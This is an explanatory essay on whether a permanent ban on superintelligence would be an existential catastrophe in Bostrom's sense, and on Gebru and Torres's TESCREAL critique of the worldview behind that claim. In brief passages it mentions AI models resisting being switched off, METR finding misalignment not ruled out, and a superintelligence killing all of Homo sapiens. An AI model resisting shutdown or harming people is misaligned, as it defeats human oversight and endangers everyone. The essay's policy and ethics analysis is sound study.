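# The TESCREAL critique and the claim that never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe

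## Why would never building superintelligence count as an existential catastrophe?

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in practically every domain. Most of the argument about it concerns what would happen if somebody built one. A smaller dispute concerns a future in which humanity survives, lives decently for as long as the Earth can support it, and never builds superintelligence. That future may count as an existential catastrophe, the same category as human extinction, under a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres reject the vision of the future behind this judgment and trace it to a family of movements they call TESCREAL. The dispute matters in practice now because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September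 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would outlaw the technology.

### What the definitions cover

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An outcome can meet the second condition without anyone dying. Bostrom sorted the outcomes into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but humankind never develops into posthumanity, meaning a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that gradually loses whatever made it valuable.

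If humanity never builds superintelligence, and for that reason never becomes posthuman, it has suffered what Bostrom calls a crunch. One of his examples is close to this case. In it, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, uses surveillance or mind control to secure its government against revolt, and permanently stops technological progress. Bostrom thought crunches were much less probable than bangs, and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

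Bostrom revised the scheme in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The potential at stake became the potential for *desirable* future development, and the crunch became "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, defined as control over nature and economic productivity close to the feasible maximum. (The other three classes became extinction, a technological maturity that is flawed beyond repair, and a good maturity that later falls to ruin.) Stagnation can result from a collapse with no recovery, endless cycles of collapse, or a plateau, where progress levels off far below the maximum. A permanent ban on superintelligence would count as a plateau. The paper also changed what humanity must not fail to reach, from a kind of being in the 2002 version to a level of capability, which Bostrom valued for what people could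 do with it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and wrote that a permanent freeze on technology would probably itself be an existential catastrophe.

### The inference

None of these definitions mentions superintelligence, so the verdict needs further premises. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

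1. Humanity's potential includes a vast posthuman future, spread over many star systems and lasting for an enormous time.
2. Humanity cannot reach that future without superintelligence.
3. Forgoing superintelligence, unlike delaying it, is permanent.
4. What humanity can achieve without it is a tiny fraction of its potential.
5. Value that humanity could have realised and never does counts as a loss.

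It follows that forgoing superintelligence is a permanent and drastic loss of potential, which is what the definition requires.

Support for the second premise usually comes from what a superintelligence could do for research. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that it would be "the most important invention ever made", because it would carry out scientific work with superhuman efficiency and so speed up every other technology. The fifth premise can rest on several theories of value. The one that gives it the most force is the Total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing, whoever has it. (Whether people who never exist can lose anything is a separate question, and a hard one.)

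The fourth premise is arithmetic, and Torres (2025) reports both of the numbers it needs in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. The smaller number comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who supposed that our species lasts another 10 million years, with a fixed population of about five billion and lifetimes of 100 years. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes and a total of 500 trillion (5 × 10¹⁴) future people. The larger number is an estimate popular among longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They calculate that planet-sized computers powered by whole stars could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital people across the universe.

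If the lives are equally good on average, the ratio of lives is the ratio of value:

5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁵⁸ = 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴

So the Earthbound future keeps about 5 parts in 10⁴⁴ of the potential. If humanity lasted a billion years instead of 10 million, with twice the population, the share would rise only to 1 part in 10⁴¹. Extinction tomorrow would leave a share of zero, but on the Total view it falls in the same range as an Earthbound future with 500 trillion decent lives, because the difference between them is negligible compared with what both miss.

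If the rule is to maximise expected wellbeing, a sceptic gains little by objecting that the 10⁵⁸ lives are very unlikely ever to exist. Suppose that building superintelligence has a probability *p* of leading to the large future and otherwise leads to nothing. Its expected total exceeds Sagan's 500 trillion whenever *p* is greater than 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and nobody can claim to know that the chance is lower than that. Decision theorists call a theory fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit settle every choice, and many of them count this against the theory. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to distrust the calculation, whatever they think about posthumans.

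The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the large number more directly. His model, described in a published summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, discounts the value of each century by the chance that humanity has already died out. If every century is worth *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and removing this century's risk entirely adds only *v*. At a risk of 10 percent per century, humanity can expect nine more centuries of value, far too little time to fill the universe. The future reaches the astronomical figure only if the risk falls close to zero and stays there.

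Defenders of the inference can reply that superintelligence would itself reduce the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues what people want, to help states avoid war and to counter new bioweapons. But then the size of the loss from never building superintelligence depends on a forecast about security, and someone who doubts the forecast should estimate that loss to be many orders of magnitude smaller.

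### Why a pause gets a different verdict

Under the same style of reasoning, delay matters comparatively little. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the premise that every year without space settlement forgoes good lives that people could have lived. He still concluded that utilitarians should maximise the probability that settlement eventually happens, and care much less about when.

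The reason is the length of the future. Suppose that a spacefaring civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A delay of *d* years then loses *d*/1,000,000,000 of the total, while raising the probability that the civilisation arises by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total in expectation. The two balance when *d* is 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gave. A fifty-year pause loses 5 parts in 100 million, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than that.

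Waiting also prolongs exposure to other extinction risks, which probably matters more than the lost time. If dangers unrelated to AI carry a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, a fifty-year pause reduces the expected value of the future by about half a percent, some 100,000 times the loss from the delay itself. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites a model by D. Binder in which waiting is worthwhile only as long as safety work raises the odds of a good outcome proportionally faster than background hazards lower them.

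A permanent ban, by contrast, gives up everything except the 5 parts in 10⁴⁴. On the Total view, with all five premises in place, even building superintelligence with a 99.9 percent risk of extinction would be better than never building it. Few people will accept that conclusion, and it depends heavily on the ban being permanent. A fifty-year pause that lowered the risk by any noticeable amount would easily be better than either option.

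Real policies fall between a pause and a ban, because a measure intended as temporary may become permanent. In an invented example, building now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, building after a long moratorium carries a 5 percent risk, and the moratorium has a probability *q* of never ending. Ignoring background hazards, the moratorium is the better choice if (1 − *q*) × 0.95 exceeds 0.80, or if *q* is below about 16 percent. The disagreement is then about political institutions and no longer depends on the size of the universe.

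Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire if it "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He describes two ways this could happen. People often discount imminent downsides far more steeply than distant ones, so they may postpone the launch each time its date arrives. Or the people in charge may always belong to a group that gains from waiting, neither very old nor very sick, even as its membership changes over the decades. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement. That risk is greater under a single dominant actor or a tightly enforced global ban, because the work could not continue elsewhere. It is also greater where a political movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful.

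### Who draws the conclusion

The most explicit recent statement of this view comes from a critic, Torres (2026), who sets it out in order to condemn it. *AI Safety, Explained* goes back to the debate that followed Bill Joy's 2000 *Wired* article, in which Joy, a computer scientist, proposed moratoria on whole fields of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Torres counts superintelligence as part of robotics. Giving up these technologies would have meant giving up the posthuman future, which Torres writes was "completely unacceptable" to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On Torres's account, Bostrom then defined existential risk so that failing to develop the technologies would itself be an existential catastrophe.

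Torres glosses an existential risk as any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's crunch category, but it goes too far as a reading of his whole definition. The general definition refers only to "potential", so anyone who thinks that humanity's best possible future is a modest one can use it unchanged. The posthumans come from the argument's first premise, not from the definition.

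Bostrom's more recent case for building superintelligence, in a 2026 paper, counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing, and finds that launching it at once would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97 percent. Because this calculation leaves out people not yet born, it can't show that forgoing superintelligence is an existential catastrophe. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, a *Wired* interview of May 2026, Steven Levy objected that if AI kills everyone, no more people are born either. Bostrom answered that he had been very concerned with that, but that the paper looks at what would be best for people alive today.

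In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had planned a second analysis, from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but had set it aside for future work "which might never get done". Under the LessWrong copy, he told a critic that he would not defend the paper's focus on existing people as the correct stance, all things considered. So as of 2026, Bostrom regards a permanent ban as a bad outcome, but the argument that it would be an existential catastrophe still rests on his work from 2002 to 2013.

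Few people argue that superintelligence should never be built, even among those who want to stop AI development. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, but Bostrom points out that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to do it safely. They disagree with him about timing and risk. Gebru and Torres disagree with both sides about whether it should be built at all.

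### Where the premises give way

Permanence is the easiest premise to doubt. Legislatures repeal laws, states leave treaties, and a ban in one country doesn't bind the others. When Bostrom imagined a government that could hold back technology forever, he had to assume it could suppress every insurrection. A ban that lasted a thousand years and then lapsed would take up a millionth of a billion-year future, and humanity would face whatever background risk existed in the meantime. It would be a catastrophe on Bostrom's terms only if something else destroyed humanity before it lapsed, or if people kept refusing to build superintelligence after every reason for refusing was gone. The Sanders–Casar bill could at most contribute to such an outcome.

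The second premise is ambiguous. Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence covers any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains, whether it runs on a digital computer, cultured brain tissue or something else. Under that definition, the premise is nearly a tautology, because posthumans with much greater intellectual capacities would themselves be superintelligences or close to it. If the premise refers only to AI systems, which are what a ban would forbid, it is an uncertain empirical claim that no other route exists. Enhanced humans might do the research. Emulations of human brains, which Bostrom said in 2002 might arrive before human-level AI, might do it too, though a strict ban could well cover them. Ordinary people with narrower AI tools might also do it, but much more slowly.

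Delay also matters little. If the route to the stars without superintelligence took a million years longer, the argument from *Astronomical Waste* would put the lost time at a tenth of one percent. So never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe only if superintelligence were indispensable for reaching the stars, or if it made humanity so much more likely to survive on the way that the slower route would almost certainly fail. The second claim is more plausible, and it depends on the forecast about security that Thorstad's model exposed.

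Another problem is that the fourth premise sets no threshold for what counts as "drastic". Torres also reports an estimate of 10⁴⁵ digital people per century for the Milky Way alone. A civilisation that filled this galaxy with happy lives at that rate for a billion years, but never left it, would produce 10⁵² lives. That is a millionth of the 10⁵⁸, so by the fraction alone it too would have lost nearly all of its potential. Anyone reluctant to call that a catastrophe is judging the future by how much good it contains, and by that standard a future with Sagan's 500 trillion people may not be a catastrophe either.

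"Potential" can also mean two things. If it means what remains open to humanity, a society that could build superintelligence but repeatedly declines to do so destroys nothing, because each generation passes the option on to the next. If it means what humanity will in fact achieve, that society forfeits it. The definitions refer to curtailing and destroying potential, which fits the first meaning better, but the numbered argument needs the second, unless the refusal somehow closes the option permanently. Bostrom gives some support to the first meaning in his 2013 paper, where he argues that our present understanding of value may well be confused and that humanity should preserve its ability to recognise what matters and steer accordingly. A long refusal that stayed open to revision would be compatible with that advice.

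In 2002 Bostrom had attached a condition of this kind to extinction. He wrote that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster, and he treated the opposite assumption as implicit in his definition of a bang. He set no such condition for crunches, where failing to become posthuman was enough. The 2013 definition adds one with the word "desirable", so that never reaching the posthuman future is a loss of potential only if that future would have been worth having.

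## What is the TESCREAL critique, and does the history count against the argument?

Gebru and Torres think that the posthuman future would not be worth having, but their best-known argument is about where the idea came from. They trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. (They also argue that the term "AGI" has no settled definition.)

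Gebru, an engineer, co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2020 over a paper on the costs and biases of large language models, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres describes being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. In a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the arguments from population ethics weaker than expected, and learning how earlier utopian movements had turned violent.

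### Seven names for one bundle

The acronym began as a shorthand. Gebru and Torres were drafting a paper on AGI and eugenics, and they kept having to list every movement to which each person in it belonged. Torres's example was Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, worked with the leading modern cosmist, had close ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. The letters of TESCREAL stand for:

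- Transhumanism, the project of using technology to enhance the human organism radically.
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism, which emphasises the moment when an AI system starts to improve itself and soon leaves human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism, in the modern form associated with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which adds settling space and re-engineering the universe.
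- Rationalism, a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- Effective Altruism, a community that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, which Torres regards as the view that binds the others into a single picture of what the future should be.

Gebru used the term in talks and on social media in 2023, and the *Financial Times* picked it up that May. In June, Torres explained it in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a Truthdig article that concluded a series on eugenics. The paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, followed in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*.

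### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their account of this history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. First-wave eugenics began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin. Its followers hoped to improve the "human stock" over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within one generation.

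Transhumanism connects eugenics and AGI. Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist, popularised the word in 1957. Torres describes the idea as a natural extension of eugenics, since if selective breeding could produce the best possible humans, there was no reason to stop at humans. People like Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, link transhumanism to AI. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had expected to find eugenic undertones in the field and was surprised by how direct the connection was. She reads Goertzel as wanting AGI because he wants posthumans that are not human at all.

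Modern transhumanism does descend from Huxley, but the important question is how much it inherited of what was wrong with early eugenics. Early eugenicists sterilised people by force, relied on bad science about race, and ranked human beings by worth. Transhumanists usually leave enhancement to individual choice, a position philosophers call liberal eugenics. Torres suspects that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice, but this is a prediction about politics that the lineage alone can't establish.

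The word "eugenics" covers both a state that sterilises its citizens and a person who chooses to take a drug that improves memory. The philosopher Murilo Vilaça, replying to Torres's 2025 paper on extinction, complained that the label makes a position look reprehensible before anyone has examined it. His example was the phrase "digital eugenics", which Torres had attached to a paper Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza. That paper asks what humanity might pass on to artificial successors if its extinction were certain. Elsewhere Torres had defined digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether, which Lavazza and Vilaça do not want. Torres wrote only that their paper "explores" digital eugenics, which is a weaker charge, but Vilaça is right that the word alone makes the paper look reprehensible.

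### Shared members, shared money, shared beliefs

Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres found a "significant overlap" between the communities today. According to Jaiswal, they also name Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried among the wealthy people who subscribe to the ideologies or to their vision of the future. Gebru and Torres say such people have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. At the Truthdig event, Gebru gave the examples of DeepMind, which had early money from Musk and Thiel, and Anthropic, which took hundreds of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried.

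Nobody seriously disputes that these circles overlap, but people disagree about whether they share a creed. Brennan concedes a good deal to the critics in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look to a medieval peasant like believers in liberal democracy. A name for such shared assumptions helps outsiders follow the argument.

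Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a conversation from the conversation's premises. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. David Wood, a transhumanist, similarly called TESCREAL a "lazy concept" in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, saying it attributes the worst traits of any adherent to all the others. He was responding to the magazine's interview with Torres, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, in which Sirius asked whether many people really accept the whole bundle.

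James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further in a 2023 essay and called the critique a conspiracy theory. They share some of its complaints about tech elites, but they argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. Both repeated the objection on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). Their point about the missing progressives is fair, but the label "conspiracy theory" is unfair because a conspiracy requires secret coordination, and Gebru and Torres work from published writings, public affiliations and reporting on who funded whom.

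Torres later answered sceptics of the acronym by saying that TESCREAL names the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. In November 2026 Torres added that this worldview helped to launch the race to superintelligence and, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), announced plans for an institute to oppose it. The answer holds if "dominant" means influential among founders and funders, but not if it means common in the workforce, because Brennan notes that many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. The First Monday paper allows that the ideologies can drive the race without every participant holding them, which is more careful than much of what Gebru and Torres have said since.

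### Utopia, doom and prejudice

Gebru and Torres describe AGI utopia and AGI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". Torres says the accelerationists and the doomers want the same future of digital minds, immortality and space settlement, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. This part of the critique bears most directly on the claim that never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe. If both camps want the same future, both will count its permanent loss as a disaster, and a public debate between them will leave out anyone who doesn't want that future.

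Gebru compares the outlook to a secular religion. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that doing so isn't sinister. The comparison with religion gives little support to either side, because a hope can resemble a religious one and still be reasonable.

Gebru told a more useful story at the Truthdig event. More than a decade earlier, someone had told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence should take priority over everything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous. Brennan answers that hardly anyone works on AI risk for that reason. According to Brennan, most people who worry about AI expect it to become powerful well before 2100, and philosophers in the movement treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved.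 Brennan is probably right about people's motives, but the case against a permanent ban does depend on the 10⁵⁸ possible digital lives, so Gebru's objection works better against that case than against AI safety work in general.

The paper's most personal charge is that the prejudices of the first eugenicists are "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community. As evidence, the authors quote leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. They also describe a preoccupation with IQ, which they trace to Galton's generation. Torres also cites a 1980s book in which Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, defended infanticide for some disabled babies.

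Vilaça accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is true of some members of a class is true of the whole class. He notes that Torres's 2025 paper represents transhumanists with only two texts, both by Bostrom. The quotations show that such attitudes exist among prominent people. To show that the attitudes are pervasive, someone would have to count them and compare the result with a group such as engineers or academics in general. The methods Jaiswal lists (primary sources, investigative journalism and secondary histories) can't supply that comparison. Torres recalled that once you start looking for instances "they sort of pop up everywhere", but a determined search would find the same in many large groups.

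### What the history explains

DAIR, Gebru's institute, asks on its page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* how AGI came to be a dominant goal in AI. The history partly answers this and helps explain how people came to see *not* building AGI as unacceptable. Torres points out that Bostrom first defined existential risk in terms of transhumanism and broadened the definition a year later to include utilitarian considerations. Someone who learned the concept in that form would also have learned that staying human counted as a failure.

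Gebru encountered the concept in 2015, when she asked Musk why he feared AI more than climate change. In *The REAL danger of AI*, she told Duran (2026) in November 2026 that Musk had said climate change would not kill every single human, but AI could. She now interprets the talk of utopia and apocalypse as a bid for control. In her reading, its coded message is that the technology will save humanity if the right people own it and destroy humanity if they don't. She also mentions stock market listings and defence contracts.

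That second explanation competes with the first, because if companies would pursue AGI for profit anyway, the ideology matters less to the race than the paper suggests. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, which doesn't address the missing strands. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, also fit the account poorly. Gebru says that neither belonged to the bundle and that both came to fear AI late, and she attributes Bengio's change of mind to something like religious conversion. A simpler possible explanation is that both men grew worried because they saw the systems improve.

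Even if everyone who ever thought a permanent ban would be a catastrophe learned to think so from transhumanists, and transhumanists learned their ideals from eugenicists, the ban might still be a catastrophe. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Galton's work is the standard example of why this is a mistake. He developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression while studying heredity, and they work regardless of what their users think of his politics.

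### When an origin is evidence

The origins of a belief matter when the fact that someone holds it is offered as a reason to share it. The test is whether they would have believed the claim even if it were false. Suppose that anyone drawn to transhumanist circles has a 90 percent chance of finding a posthuman future attractive, whether or not it would be good. Then their attraction to it should neither raise nor lower an outsider's estimate of the odds that such a future would be good.

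The overlap between the movements matters for the same reason. If seven independent communities each endorsed the vision, and each endorsement doubled the odds that it was sound, the odds would rise by a factor of 128. If the seven are mostly one network reading the same authors, the factor is closer to two. Brennan's defence of their diversity doesn't justify the larger factor, because the groups agree less the more independent they turn out to be.

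Money can further distort the evidence. Gebru observes that the ideology suits billionaires because it gives them a role in saving humanity without requiring them to give up their fortunes. If donors favour ideas that flatter them, the amount of research on cosmic futures is weak evidence of whether those futures are desirable.

How much the history counts against the argument depends on the premise. The claim that an Earthbound future holds only a tiny fraction of the possible lives is arithmetic, so its author's politics can't change the result. The claim that unrealised value counts as a loss relies on the Total view, and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued for maximising total happiness for reasons unrelated to eugenics. The claim that only superintelligence could make interstellar travel possible is a forecast, and outsiders who take it on trust from people with a stake in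 the technology have reason to discount it.

The premise most vulnerable to the critique is that the posthuman future would be good. It rests only on judgements about what makes a life or a civilisation go well, and those judgements came largely from a narrow group. The first eugenicists drew up lists of desirable traits without consulting people like those they meant to prevent from being born, and the lists were wrong partly for that reason. If disabled people, or people outside the rich countries, had as little say in the posthuman ideal, it probably omits things they would have mentioned. Torres's first reason for leaving the movement was that reading a wider range of scholars made the old vision seem "patently impoverished".

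The exclusion of some people is a reason to ask for their views, but any objection they raise must then be judged on its merits. Jaiswal's account of the paper contains few such objections. In that account, the paper shows who was excluded more fully than it shows what they would have said about a future in space.

The TESCREAL critique can also be judged by its origins. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarian cults to theological and political quarrels of the early and middle twentieth century. That history may be accurate, but it doesn't refute their critique, just as the link to Huxley doesn't refute Bostrom's argument.

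### Building systems that someone can test

The last part of the paper hardly depends on the history. Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI does harm now because it consumes a lot of energy, relies on datasets too large to document, and lets companies present themselves as guardians of safety while they avoid responsibility for their products. Gebru's institute has studied the workers behind these systems. At the Truthdig event she cited a *Wall Street Journal* report on Kenyans who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of this work.

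Their central argument, which is about engineering, is that builders can test a system with a specified job because they can write down what counts as success and failure. No test can cover a system whose job is "anything", so nobody can establish what it is safe to use for. They advise researchers to work on defined tasks for which safety protocols are possible. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026) for *Scientific American*, Gebru said she admires the work of Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that builds tools for language revitalisation.

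General-purpose models have since become far more capable than readers of this advice might have expected. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a general language model, in control of a simulated humanoid robot, and it succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. A field that had built only well-scoped tools would probably have no single system with that range, which is a drawback of the advice.

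But usefulness doesn't answer the argument about testing. A model can do one job well even if nobody has established what else it might do. The robot result slightly supports Gebru and Torres, because few people testing a language model would have thought to include walking. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's case that catastrophic risk from its models was low. METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

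The claim that general models "cannot be tested" is still too strong. Evaluators can check whether a model will help make a bioweapon or resist being switched off without listing everything it might do, and a regulator can approve a general model for one use and forbid another. These tests leave gaps that grow with the model's abilities, which is a good reason to slow down or restrict where the models run. But the gaps support a permanent ban only if they can never close, which Gebru and Torres would have to show separately. Their advice is also compatible with much of what Bostrom wants, since a civilisation with excellent narrow tools could keep doing science for as long as it lasted, and could return to general models once it knew how to test them.

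## Is the future that would be lost one to aim for?

*A Harmful Idea*, by Torres, imagines a humanity that decides to develop no more dangerous technology. People live in small green communities where everyone is friendly and owns a kitten, and they watch the sunset for the rest of Earth's history. By Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve. Torres finds that outrageous. Whether the classification is outrageous depends on how good the lost future would have been, and Torres gives three arguments against aiming for that future: a narrow group designed it, it could end our species, and people who believe it would be so valuable may do terrible things to bring it about.

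### A narrow idea of potential

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres wrote that longtermists understand "our potential" to include subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity and filling the universe with digital posthumans. In an essay for *Aeon* that October, Torres added a moral view close to total utilitarianism to the list.

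Torres returned to the subject in June 2023, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, and asked whom this utopia is for. Bostrom's technological maturity is a measure of productivity and control over nature, which Torres regards as a Western and capitalist ideal. The literature hardly mentions what Muslims, feminists, Afrofuturists, or queer or disabled people might want from the future, or what would be best for other animals. Torres does quote MacAskill's suggestion that if wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing, human expansion has been good for them, because it leaves fewer of them to suffer. Torres counts this against the vision, but MacAskill was at least asking what is good for the animals.

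Longtermists have a reply that doesn't depend on any particular utopia. Ord proposed in *The Precipice* that humanity should first make itself safe and then enter a "long reflection", in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for a world that preserves many cultures and political systems, so that better values have a chance to prevail. He has since used the word "viatopia" for a state from which society could steer towards a very good future without having chosen one yet. If everyone took part in choosing that future, the people Torres lists would help decide what humanity's potential is.

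Torres calls the long reflection one of the silliest ideas in the literature. A better objection is that it would be very hard to organise, because some authority would have to stop every state and company from building superintelligence while the rest of humanity was still thinking. A ban would need roughly the same enforcement, so anyone who recommends the long reflection can hardly dismiss a ban as unenforceable.

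An open-ended idea of potential also weakens the case for superintelligence. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that the best future is an Earthbound one that doesn't need superintelligence, and 10 percent confident that it is the cosmic one. If the best outcome on each view scores 1, a permanent ban scores 1 if the Earthbound view is right and about 0 if the cosmic view is right, for an average of 0.9. Building superintelligence scores at most 1 − *r*, where *r* is the risk that it wipes everyone out. Leaving aside other dangers, the ban is therefore better if that risk is above 10 percent.

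This result depends on giving both views the same scale. If they are compared by counting lives, the 10⁵⁸ possible digital people outweigh everything else, even at 10 percent confidence, but that comparison amounts to adopting the Total view before the reflection begins.

Uncertainty is a reason not to make a ban irrevocable, since the 10 percent might turn out to be right. It is at least as strong a reason not to build a superintelligence that nobody could later switch off, because that would take away the option of staying as we are. So humanity has reason to build one only if it decides, after reflection, in favour of something that requires one, or if it turns out to need superintelligent advisers to reflect well.

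Some defenders are less open-minded. In a 2026 open letter, Scott Alexander, a prominent Rationalist writer, warned that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reads this as the claim that never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe. That is a fair reading of "childhood", but "early grave" is a separate claim about survival.

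The metaphor assumes that a civilisation can grow up as a child does. We know what a child who never grows up is missing because we have met adults, but we have no adult civilisation to compare ours with. Each generation of children would also still grow up in a civilisation that stopped advancing. Torres replies that almost all of the approximately 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want digital posthumans taking over, though nobody has measured this. Even so, a vision that would transform everyone's life needs far wider support than Alexander or anyone else has shown it to have.

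### Who counts as human

People who agree that humanity must not go extinct may mean different things by "humanity". In the 2025 paper on superintelligence and extinction, Torres examines the definitions. Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that began on Earth. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, in their academic case for longtermism, use "human" for our species and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological".

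Torres combines these definitions of humanity with a minimal definition of extinction, on which humanity has gone extinct if it existed at one time and no longer exists at some later time. If a superintelligence killed every member of *Homo sapiens*, humanity would survive on Bostrom's definition, because the machine is intelligent and came from Earth. It would also survive on Greaves and MacAskill's, provided that the machine had our moral status and counted as our descendant. Torres says the event would then be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

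These philosophers can still call the killings an atrocity, and their definitions don't imply that anyone should carry them out. However, combined with the cosmic view of our potential, the broad definitions lead to the strange conclusion that it would be an existential catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* lived contentedly for 800 million years without superintelligence, but not if flourishing digital beings replaced the species within a century.

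There is still a good reason to define humanity broadly. Over the 10 million years that Sagan imagined, our descendants would probably evolve into something a biologist would no longer call *Homo sapiens*, even if they never used another computer. Few people would regard that as an end of humanity worth preventing. The broad definitions are a problem only if they lead someone to treat a sudden replacement as morally equivalent to a slow change that nobody suffers from.

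Torres goes further and calls much of the TESCREAL movement "pro-extinctionist". The word usually describes people such as the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humanity ceased to exist and that the right way to do this is to stop having children. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, applies it to two further groups. AI successionists want autonomous machines to inherit the world, even if humans die out. The other group rejects this and wants posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers.

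Torres calls the second group pro-extinctionist, even though its members hope to live forever, because the term refers here to the extinction of our biological species. If everyone became software, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, even if the resulting minds remembered having been human. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that we must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain. Another is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations.

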